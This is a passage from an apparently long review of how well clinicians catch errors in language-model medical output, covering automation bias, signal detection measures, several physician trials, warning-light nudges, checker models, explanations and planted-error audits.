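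The results above give this proposal some support. When clinicians and GPT-4 worked on the same six cases, the teams scored no higher than the model alone, and the clinicians still spent more than ten minutes on each case. When PreA and the specialists did separate jobs, consultations became shorter. But Everett and colleagues scored the quality of the reasoning, while Tao and colleagues timed the visits, so these trials do not show that separating the work produces better diagnoses.

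Separating the tasks also removes a safeguard. When the model and the clinician do the same task, a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. If only the model takes the history and only the clinician interprets it, they have no answers to compare, and a false "no recent travel" goes unchallenged.

A clinic could deliberately have the model and the clinician cover some of the same questions. The model might take the whole history, and the clinician might ask again about the three or four facts that would most change the list of diagnoses, such as recent travel for a patient with chest pain and breathlessness. The clinician would need to ask before reading the model's version, because someone who has just read "no recent travel" is likely to ask a leading question, such as "You haven't travelled recently, have you?"

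## Whether clinicians notice fluent model errors

If the clinician does not ask the patient again, the false "no recent travel" stays in the case until somebody notices it while reading. Sign-off relies on the clinician noticing such errors. Researchers have tested how often clinicians do so by showing them model output with known errors and recording what they accept and change.

Reviewing a model's output is a detection task, like looking for a tumour on a scan, and two rates measure how well a reviewer does it. The *catch rate* is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer detects. The *false override rate* is the share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose a clinician reviews 100 summaries, of which 10 contain an error, and corrects 6 of those 10 but wrongly changes 9 of the other 90. The catch rate is 60% and the false override rate is 10%,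 yet most of the clinician's changes (9 out of 15) are mistaken.

A catch rate means little without the false override rate, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch 100% of errors. False overrides also do harm. Independent raters found, for example, that doctors who edited g-AMIE's notes made its diagnoses worse more often than better. The trade magazine Medical Economics describes a wider pattern called *algorithm aversion*, in which people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The same clinician could show both algorithm aversion and its apparent opposite, automation bias, by rejecting correct advice that conflicts with a first impression and accepting wrong advice that reads well.

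### Ability to tell and readiness to object

Two reviewers can catch the same share of a model's errors for different reasons. One cannot tell right output from wrong, while the other can but rarely objects. *Signal detection theory* provides separate measures of how well a reviewer can tell right from wrong and how readily they object. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for problems such as picking out a radar echo from noise.

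In this theory, every output leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but the two ranges overlap, because some true statements look odd and some false ones look fine. The reviewer objects whenever the doubt passes a personal threshold. If doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs, the two rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

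d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer is guessing, and a d′ of 2 means the average wrong output causes two standard deviations more doubt than the average right one. c is the reviewer's threshold, and a positive value means the reviewer leans towards accepting.

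A fluent error lowers d′, the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, because its style gives no extra reason for doubt. Automation bias can also lower d′ when clinicians skip their own search for evidence, because they then have less to compare the output with. If they do search but give the model the benefit of the doubt, the bias raises their threshold for rejecting its output. Accepting a wrong answer does not by itself prove automation bias, since the clinician might have made the same mistake alone, as doctors in the Spanish test of a live assistant often did.

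*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) provides data for both rates from 137 trainee general practitioners at four Chinese hospitals. GPT-4o answered 386 medical examination questions and explained each answer, and senior doctors checked the results. The trainees then judged a selection in which half the answers were wrong. They worked in groups at each centre so that they couldn't look anything up. The study counts accepting a correct answer as a "hit", so both rates have to be calculated by subtracting its acceptance figures from 100%. The median trainee accepted 86% of correct answers and 74% of wrong ones, which gives a false override rate of 14% and a catch rate of 26%.

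The average d′ was 0.39. The two medians give a similar value, 0.44, with a threshold of 0.86. The trainees could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and they also had a strong tendency to accept both. The table shows what would happen if only their ability to tell them apart or only their tendency to accept them changed.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees as measured | 26% | 14% |
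| Same ability, no leaning either way | 59% | 41% |
| Same ability, suspicious enough to catch 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Much better ability (d′ of 2), same false overrides | 82% | 14% |

If the trainees simply became more suspicious, they would catch most errors but also reject most correct answers. Something similar happened on the examination's clinical cases, where the trainees objected more readily than on knowledge questions but were less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. They were therefore poor reviewers where review was most needed, since by the senior doctors' count GPT-4o answered 44.2% of the clinical cases correctly, compared with 80.1% of all questions.

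### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The best threshold depends on how common errors are. If half of all outputs are wrong, a slight doubt is a good reason to object. If one in fifty is wrong, the same slight doubt is probably a false alarm. For a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the theory gives this threshold:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)]

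The next table applies it to a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly.

| Outputs with an error | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 46% | 2% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 0.2% |

The reviewer is equally able and conscientious in every row. The catch rate falls from 84% to 17% only because the reviewer needs stronger grounds to object when errors are rarer. Psychologists have found the same pattern in visual search, where people miss a larger share of rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, than of common ones. People also tend to stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything. A clinician who has checked fifty summaries and found nothing wrong has some reason to read the next one faster.

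A hospital should expect errors to be rare in a well-configured system. Asgari and colleagues made major hallucinations rarer by rewriting the model's instructions. If a hospital improves its model, its clinicians may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, though fewer errors may still reach patients overall.

Higher stakes should lead reviewers to catch more errors. If the reviewer in the table treats a missed error as ten times as bad as a false override, the best threshold drops, and the catch rate for errors that occur once in fifty outputs rises from 17% to 58%. This assumes that clinicians lower their threshold when a mistake would be dangerous.

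It also helps if clinicians learn from experience when a machine is unreliable, but Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians can be slow to do so. In two experiments, an AI wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment. The physicians trusted the classification and did not use the available information to override it. In the second experiment, the treatment worked for nobody, and the physicians did not realise this. The AI gave a classification without a written argument, so fluent wording cannot explain the result.

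### A trial with trained physicians

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors follow wrong diagnostic advice from a language model in a randomized trial. They ran it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and published it in NEJM AI in April 2026. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

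Each physician, taking part in person or by video, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary references but did not have to. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations as the model had written them. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

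For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the diagnosis they thought most likely and up to three next steps. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. Under the registered marking scheme, the most accurate leading diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative earned 9, and each correct piece of evidence earned 1. A physician who adopted the model's wrong diagnosis therefore lost far more points than one who copied a weak argument.

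In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Sam Ashoo, a physician who writes a newsletter on medical AI, reports that in the journal's main comparison, accuracy was 90% in the group given error-free advice and 76% in the group whose advice contained errors (Ashoo, 2026). These figures match the scores for the leading diagnosis in the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which also gives the score for the whole answer.

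| Score | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |
| Whole answer | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |

Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had planned to detect differences as small as 8 points with 50 physicians, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025). The effect was well above 8 points, even with six fewer physicians than planned.

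The averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because the second group also received sound advice on three cases. If its physicians did as well as the others on those, the whole gap came from the three flawed cases. The unadjusted gap in the leading diagnosis was 14.4 points across all six cases, so it would be about 29 points across those three. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% in each group consulted it. If the rest were unaffected, the gap on the flawed cases would be around 40 points among those who did.

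The trial compared doctors given wrong advice with doctors given correct advice, and no group worked without a model. Some of the gap may therefore come from correct advice raising scores rather than wrong advice lowering them. The vignette scores also do not measure how often doctors noticed the errors, because a doctor who doubted the advice but had no better idea would score the same as one who never questioned it.

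The trial also cannot show what training adds, because every participant had it. Ashoo writes that AI literacy training and access to standard medical resources made no difference to automation bias, but the trial cannot support this claim because it had no comparison group without them. Untrained doctors might have done much worse, or just as badly. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, concludes more narrowly that wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

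### Experiments with other kinds of output

A September 2026 study in npj Digital Medicine measured more directly how often clinicians catch errors. According to Ashoo, junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They detected no more when the clinical stakes were higher. This weighs against the idea that clinicians become quicker to suspect an error when a mistake would be dangerous, although they may not have recognised which mistakes were dangerous.

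Ashoo gives no false alarm rate for these clinicians, so the 15.8% could mean very different things. If they objected to 2% of the correct statements, their d′ was about 1.05, which means they could tell errors from correct statements fairly well but were very reluctant to object. If they objected to 16%, their d′ was about zero and they caught errors only by chance. Encouraging clinicians to speak up would help only in the first case.

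Practising doctors also miss many errors in a task much closer to their daily work. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a model-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians edited the drafts and "sent" them, and the researchers checked whether the errors were gone. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the erroneous drafts. Only one physician addressed all four erroneous drafts.

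At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft. Given the average number of misses, they missed all four drafts about equally often, so one unusually well-hidden mistake cannot explain the result. Of the physicians, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use. Although the drafts were messages rather than diagnoses, signing a drafted reply is much the same job as signing a drafted assessment.

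Automation bias in diagnosis was well known before hospitals had language models. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to classify mammograms next to suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right in 82.3% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 45.5% when it was not, although the image in front of them was all the evidence they needed to reject a wrong suggestion. Sánchez's review includes an automation-bias experiment in mammography and a separate eye-tracking study of readers. It rates the evidence for such harm as a "signal", meaning that the evidence comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't show how large the harm is or how long it lasts.

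The explanations that language models give for wrong suggestions seem to add to the harm. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered their diagnostic accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly raise it above that of students who saw no explanation. DHInsights describes another experiment, in which lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% when they saw a wrong AI answer alone and by 21.1% when a language model's explanation came with it. When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy by 13.4%. Lay people are poorly equipped to judge a medical argument, but explanations can sway doctors too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes a researcher named Xu, whose group found that physicians deferred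 particularly strongly when they read a model's explanation first.

### Why text is harder to check than a score

When software returns a risk score for a mammogram, the radiologist has one claim to consider and can look at the same image. A paragraph from a language model may make ten claims and draw a conclusion from them. Ashoo divides verifying such a paragraph into three checks. The reviewer must confirm that the cited source exists and contains what the model attributes to it, that the model has interpreted the source correctly, including its limits and exclusions, and that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient.

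Suppose a model writes of the 58-year-old with chest pain: "No recent travel. The blood test for clots is negative. According to the guideline, a negative test makes pulmonary embolism very unlikely." The clinician looks up the guideline and finds the sentence, which completes the first check. The second check takes longer, because the clinician has to notice that the guideline applies the statement only to patients whose probability of embolism was already low. For the third, the clinician has to decide whether this patient's probability was low, which depends on the flight that the model left out. The citation is real and the argument is coherent, but the conclusion is wrong for this patient.

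A clinician who finds a false reference in a model's answer has found a real fault but has learned little about whether the answer is correct. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 scored above the average for senior residents on a postgraduate orthopaedic examination, but about a third of its references were invented or misrepresented. These faults occurred with both right and wrong answers. The model's reasoning was a somewhat better guide, as it was usually of high quality when the answer was right and often incomplete or inconsistent when the answer was wrong. However, the researchers did not formally score the reasoning behind wrong answers.

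In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch between whether models' answers were correct and whether evidence supported them. They gave GPT-5, o3-mini and the older GPT-3.5 the reports of 97 clinical trials and asked a standard set of questions about how biased each trial's results might be. For every answer, a search program found the five most relevant passages in the report, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported the answer.

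After the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, the models agreed with human experts on roughly 80% to 98% of answers, depending on the topic, but the passages supported only 60% to 65% of the models' answers. On the overall risk of bias, GPT-5 agreed with the experts every time, yet the share of its answers that were supported was 37 percentage points lower. The models therefore often gave an acceptable verdict with a justification that a reader could not trace to the document.

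The true share of supported statements is probably somewhat higher than measured. Support rose as the judge received more passages, so the search may have missed evidence elsewhere in the report. The judge was also one of the models under test. Assessing a trial for bias differs from diagnosing a patient, though both require the model to read a long document and justify a conclusion from it. Missing sources are too common to be a useful warning sign for reviewers. A reviewer who objected to every unsupported statement in Liang's data would wrongly override the model many times.

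Errors that fail only the third check may be the hardest to notice. *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* describes most of the model's hallucinations as small departures within otherwise plausible advice, not invented drugs or references. GPT-5 repeatedly recommended the bone drug zoledronic acid every six months for three years, a schedule doctors use for osteoporosis and not for cancer. Three of the four experts marked the advice as incorrect and the fourth called it a hallucination. These experts knew the cancer schedules and were looking for faults, but a generalist who looked up the drug would find a genuine source giving the same dose and interval.

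Ashoo finds little direct evidence on how often physicians detect a wrong conclusion when every citation is accurate.

All three checks miss omissions, because each starts from a statement on the page. If the summary had left out travel, the 58-year-old's clinician would have had no sentence to doubt. To notice the gap, the clinician would have needed either the full record or a mental list of what a summary for chest pain should contain. Major omissions also outnumbered major hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' notes, so an experiment that counts only false statements tests clinicians on the less common problem. Omissions affect radiologists too. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

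The model's account of its reasoning cannot fill these gaps. Ashoo points out that a model generates its explanation in the same way as the rest of its text, so the explanation may not show how the model reached its answer. A model that ranked heart attack first because the patient is 58 and has chest pain might still write a paragraph about travel and blood tests. The clinician could check every step of that paragraph without examining what produced the ranking. A sound argument is some reason to believe its conclusion, whatever its origin, but it is weak evidence that the model would reason equally well about the next patient.

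### How the limits of the evidence affect the results

In most of these experiments, researchers planted or selected the errors, which were far more frequent than they would be in a useful clinical system. Half of the answers the Chinese trainees judged were wrong, as were half of the recommendations given to one of Qazi's groups and 4 of the 18 drafts in Biro's experiment. Frequent errors give reviewers more reason to object, so clinicians probably catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than they did in these experiments. Frequent errors also exaggerate the harm to average accuracy, because a doctor who receives wrong advice in one case out of fifty has far fewer chances to follow it.

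Radiologists who are as easily misled as those in Dratsch's experiment could still do better with AI support if the AI is seldom wrong. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial in which radiologists read mammograms either with AI support or by the usual double reading. Among 105,934 women, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, and an interim analysis showed the same rate of false positives in both groups. The MASAI system marked and scored images, however, and no comparable trial has tested written diagnostic advice.

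Planting an error also affects how hard it is to find, but it is less clear whether it makes the error harder or easier to spot. A researcher who wants a subtle error may write one that is harder to spot than most natural mistakes, which would lower the catch rate. But an inserted error can also be easier to spot because it clashes with the text around it, whereas a model that makes a mistake early tends to write the rest to match.

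Simulated cases remove some of a clinician's best chances to catch a mistake. A real patient can say "but I flew back from Sydney last week", and a real record lets a suspicious doctor look further. The Chinese trainees could not look anything up. In this respect, the experiments understate clinicians' ability to catch errors. In other respects, the experiments were easier than practice. Participants knew that researchers were assessing them. Qazi's physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, while specialists spent about 15 seconds on a report from the intake chatbot PreA. The trainees' whole task was to judge whether answers were right, whereas a busy doctor may not be asking whether they are.

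Many of the participants were beginners. The trainees were 26 on average and more than a third had never used AI, and Teng and colleagues tested novice students. Experienced clinicians know more, so these studies probably understate how many errors they would catch. But the difference may be modest. Biro's participants were primary care physicians and still missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and Dratsch's most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

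The main experiments on diagnostic text used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models make fewer mistakes, so the harm per case is probably lower today than these studies imply. Clinicians may also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, because these are rarer and, if GPT-5's advice on radiation oncology is typical, many consist of true information applied to the wrong patient.

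## What makes clinicians catch more or fewer errors

A remedy can raise the catch rate by helping reviewers tell wrong output from right, or by making them more likely to reject any output. Extra suspicion does more harm as models improve, because there is more correct advice to reject. Yet few studies of remedies report the false override rate (how often reviewers reject correct advice) as well as the catch rate.

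### Warning signals

The most direct remedy is to show clinicians which outputs to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their study followed up the trial in which flawed GPT-4o advice lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult a ready-made ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

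The control group saw only the recommendations, while the treatment group also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, displayed at the top of the panel as a reminder that the model makes mistakes. The other was a confidence rating for the recommendation, with a coloured light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the researchers set the colour by averaging the confidence ratings that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself gave the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's baseline accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. Even a green light came with a standard warning about AI.

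Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in graded the physician's list of diagnoses, evidence for and against them, final diagnosis and next steps. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that an easy change to the screen can improve decisions, although the true effect could be quite small.

The score does not separate errors caught from correct advice rejected. It includes three cases with sound advice, so a nudge that made physicians reject everything would have lost them points. But half of the recommendations were wrong, which favours any remedy that increases doubt. Suppose the nudge raised scores by 18 points on cases with wrong advice and lowered them by 3 points on cases with sound advice. The average gain would be 7.5 points, close to the trial's result. If only one recommendation in fifty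 were wrong, the same nudge would lower the average score by about 2.6 points.

The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how well it had done on similar past cases did, especially when it was confident but wrong. If physicians respond in the same way, the coloured light probably helped more than the accuracy figure, because only the light changed from case to case.

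### A second model as checker

The coloured light was in effect a second opinion from other models. Such a signal does harm when those models miss an error, because a physician who sees green has less reason to look further than one who sees no light.

In a hypothetical example, a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Without a checker to flag errors, clinicians catch 40% of them and wrongly change 5% of the correct outputs. They look harder at outputs that a checker marks red, catching 80% of the errors among them but wrongly changing 20% of the correct ones. They relax when the checker leaves an output unmarked, and the rates fall to 20% and 2%. The table compares two checkers that each mark 90 correct outputs red but find different numbers of errors.

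| | No signal | Checker finds most errors | Checker misses most errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs marked red | None | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs caught by clinicians | 40 | 62 | 32 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 45 | 34 | 34 |

With these figures, the signal raises the catch rate only if it marks more than a third of the errors. The weaker checker would still be popular, because clinicians would work faster and change fewer correct outputs.

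A checker is less likely to find the first model's errors if it shares that model's weaknesses. Two models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistake about a drug or a disease. They can also make the same mistake because they were given the same information. If the hospital gives the second model only the summary of the 58-year-old with chest pain, the model has no way to detect that "no recent travel" is false. If it also receives the original notes, it can find the flight. The information a checker receives may therefore matter as much as which company built it.

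The nudge trial probably understates this problem. Researchers inserted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating flawed text that it might never have written. In ordinary use, it would be rating its own mistakes and may well give them high confidence ratings. Averaging over three models helps, but one overconfident rating can still change the light's colour. Suppose ChatGPT's baseline accuracy is 80%, the two outside models' confidence ratings are both 75% and GPT-5.1's is 95%. The average is about 82%, so the light is orange. Without GPT-5.1's rating, the average would be 75% and the light would be red.

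The researchers planned to compare the nudge's effect across the three colours. This could show what physicians do when flawed advice is marked with a reassuring colour, but only if the checkers missed some of the planted errors.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

An explanation gives the clinician something to check besides the conclusion. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanation's format matters. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.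 The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

They then counted how often the radiologist's diagnosis differed from the model's first choice. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was also right or wrong.

| Format | Model's accuracy | Gain over control group | Wrong diagnoses overridden | Correct diagnoses overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 69–75% | 10–19% |
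| Ranked list | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 70% | 6–9% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance. Radiologists who saw the reasoning overrode wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis, so the gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones. This supports a narrower claim than Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that visible reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. These radiologists were also no more likely to reject a correct diagnosis when the reasoning behind it was wrong, although one would expect them to be if they were checking each step.

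Part of the gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for this, but its advantage was no longer significant when the analysis included only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong. The evidence about errors is also limited, since the model was wrong in only four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with a bare diagnosis and seven with a list.

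The result for the ranked list is more worrying because most diagnostic systems tested so far produce one. In three of the seven cases where the first choice was wrong, the correct diagnosis was further down the list, yet radiologists mostly stayed with the first. A list is supposed to keep readers from settling on a diagnosis too early, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make it look complete, so readers stop thinking of others.

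Explanations also affect experts and lay people differently. In one experiment, lay people judging photographs of moles lost more accuracy when a language model explained a wrong answer than when they saw the wrong answer alone. The same experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, described in the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; Columbia DBMI dates the Nature Medicine publication to August 2026). The physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three diagnoses. An image classifier that was right about 79% of the time then offered its own diagnosis. Some physicians saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images.

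The classifier's advice raised the physicians' accuracy on the first diagnosis by 21.5 points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. The overall gain was smallest with written explanations, at 17.7 points, compared with about 26 for the prediction alone, though that difference could be due to chance. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes lead author Orson Xu's interpretation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

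That may be right, but the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall, because their first diagnosis without AI was correct in only 11.5% of cases. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis would score zero both times, so accuracy does not measure how many followed bad advice. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for Xu's view, because the students relied on the AI more. The physicians' resistance also had limits. When the AI's answer came first, written explanations produced the largest rise in the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right.

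An explanation written to justify a diagnosis already chosen can persuade readers without helping them judge whether the diagnosis is right. In this experiment, the classifier chose the diagnosis and GPT-4V then wrote a justification for it. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape, border and colour in terms that fitted melanoma. An argument that sounds equally good for right and wrong answers has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' theorem, so reading it should not change the odds that the answer is right.

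An explanation helps the reader catch errors when it points to evidence that the model did not generate. A dermatologist who reads "the border is irregular" can look at the border and disagree. A person who cannot tell an irregular border from a normal one has to trust the statement, and then treats it as a second reason to believe the diagnosis. Even an experienced clinician who reads "no recent travel" in a summary has to trust it until they open the record or ask the patient.

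### Links from each claim to the record

Software can make a summary quicker to check by linking each statement to the passage it came from. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education in the age of generative AI, reports earlier research finding that people defer more when checking is harder, so links should reduce deference. They should also reduce false overrides, since a clinician who doubts a true but surprising statement can confirm it in seconds instead of deleting it.

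Links work best for positive statements that come from one place in the record, such as "takes warfarin". They work less well for negative statements such as "no recent travel", because a model may write this when it found no mention of travel, which leaves no passage to link to. The software could helpfully mark such a line as unsupported. But going by Liang and colleagues' results, many acceptable statements would get the same warning, and clinicians would probably begin to ignore it.

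A link to the wrong passage may be worse than no link, because it looks like proof to a clinician who does not open it. A hospital can easily count how often clinicians open the links before signing.

Software might help clinicians notice omissions by displaying the original notes with every passage used in the summary highlighted. The note about the long flight would then stand out as unused. Links from the summary cannot reveal an omission because they lead only to passages the summary used. The clinician would still have to look through the notes, but could skip the highlighted parts.

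### Inserting known errors

A hospital can measure how often its clinicians catch errors by planting some in summaries and counting how many the clinicians correct. Airport security uses a similar method, projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The hospital's software has to reveal and remove each planted error as soon as the clinician signs the summary, before anyone acts on it.

Planted errors should also make clinicians more alert, because people object more readily when errors are common. We can roughly estimate the size of this effect with signal detection theory. Suppose the reviewer described earlier, whose d′ is 2 and who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, checks 1,000 summaries, 20 of which contain a natural error. The hospital plants errors in 80 others, so one summary in ten is wrong, and the reviewer adjusts to the new rate.

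| | No planted errors | 80 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Natural errors caught, out of 20 | 3 | 9 |
| Correct summaries wrongly changed | 2 | 16 |

The reviewer catches six more natural errors and spoils 14 more correct summaries. This is worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a needless edit, as it often does in diagnosis. The calculation assumes that planted errors look like natural ones. If planted errors are easier to spot, reviewers may learn to look only for them, and the hospital will overestimate its safety.

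Planting errors also changes how often clinicians catch errors, which is what the hospital is trying to measure. A hospital that plants errors for a month and then stops should therefore not expect the measured rate to last.

Measuring a clinician's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If a clinician catches 12 of 20, the true rate could be roughly 40% to 80%. With 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. A department can pool results from all its doctors, so it can get a usable overall figure much sooner than it can rank them individually. To measure false overrides as well, someone has to check the edits that clinicians make to summaries with no planted error.

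### AI training and medical experience

Training in how language models fail is the easiest remedy for hospitals to adopt, but its effect on error detection is poorly understood. All the physicians in both of Qazi's trials had such training (at least 10 hours in the nudge trial), so neither trial can show its effect. Cusacovich and colleagues write that language-model support may help more when physicians have had such training, but better overall scores would not prove that trained physicians catch more errors.

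In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both of these groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Because every student heard the lecture, the exercise cannot show whether the lecture helped.

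A lecture telling clinicians to be sceptical may only make them object more often to both correct and incorrect output. To learn to tell the two apart, they probably need to practise on real outputs and get feedback on which were wrong. Wang's participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI any better, and Wang suggests that people learn how far to trust a system through exposure to it rather than explanation. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining coursework with practice cases and teacher-led discussion.

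Medical experience has helped clinicians catch AI errors more consistently than training in AI has. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists were right in nearly half the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez reports that moderately experienced radiologists were right in 24.8% of these cases and inexperienced ones in 19.8%, although all three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar difference among 20 residents judging simulated breast imaging cases. Those at the higher training level had about a tenth of the odds of automation bias, although the researchers caution that a finding from such a small sample needs confirmation.

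Reviewers can recognise a fluently written error only by its content, so junior staff are a poor choice for reviewing model output. Hospitals may be tempted to use them anyway because their time is cheaper.

### Time pressure and long runs of correct output

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) tested how time pressure affects clinicians' reliance on AI. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI, with a time limit for some of the images. AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to worsen their effect on accuracy. It also moved the experts' estimates closer to the AI's.

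When the answer is a percentage, an expert can move part of the way towards the AI's answer. A clinician reviewing a written diagnosis usually has to accept or replace it, so the same influence could lead clinicians to accept more diagnoses outright. The study had too few participants to rule out a modest rise in reversals as well. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that they checked the AI's answer.

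Long runs of correct output can also make clinicians less watchful. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten AI suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. They did not test a group without the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much the run contributed to clinicians' errors. In a hospital, a run might be hundreds of summaries long. Planted errors interrupt it without waiting for the model to make a dangerous mistake.

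### Loss of skill

Clinicians may also catch fewer errors over the years because they get less practice at the work they are checking. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software before and after doctors began using it.

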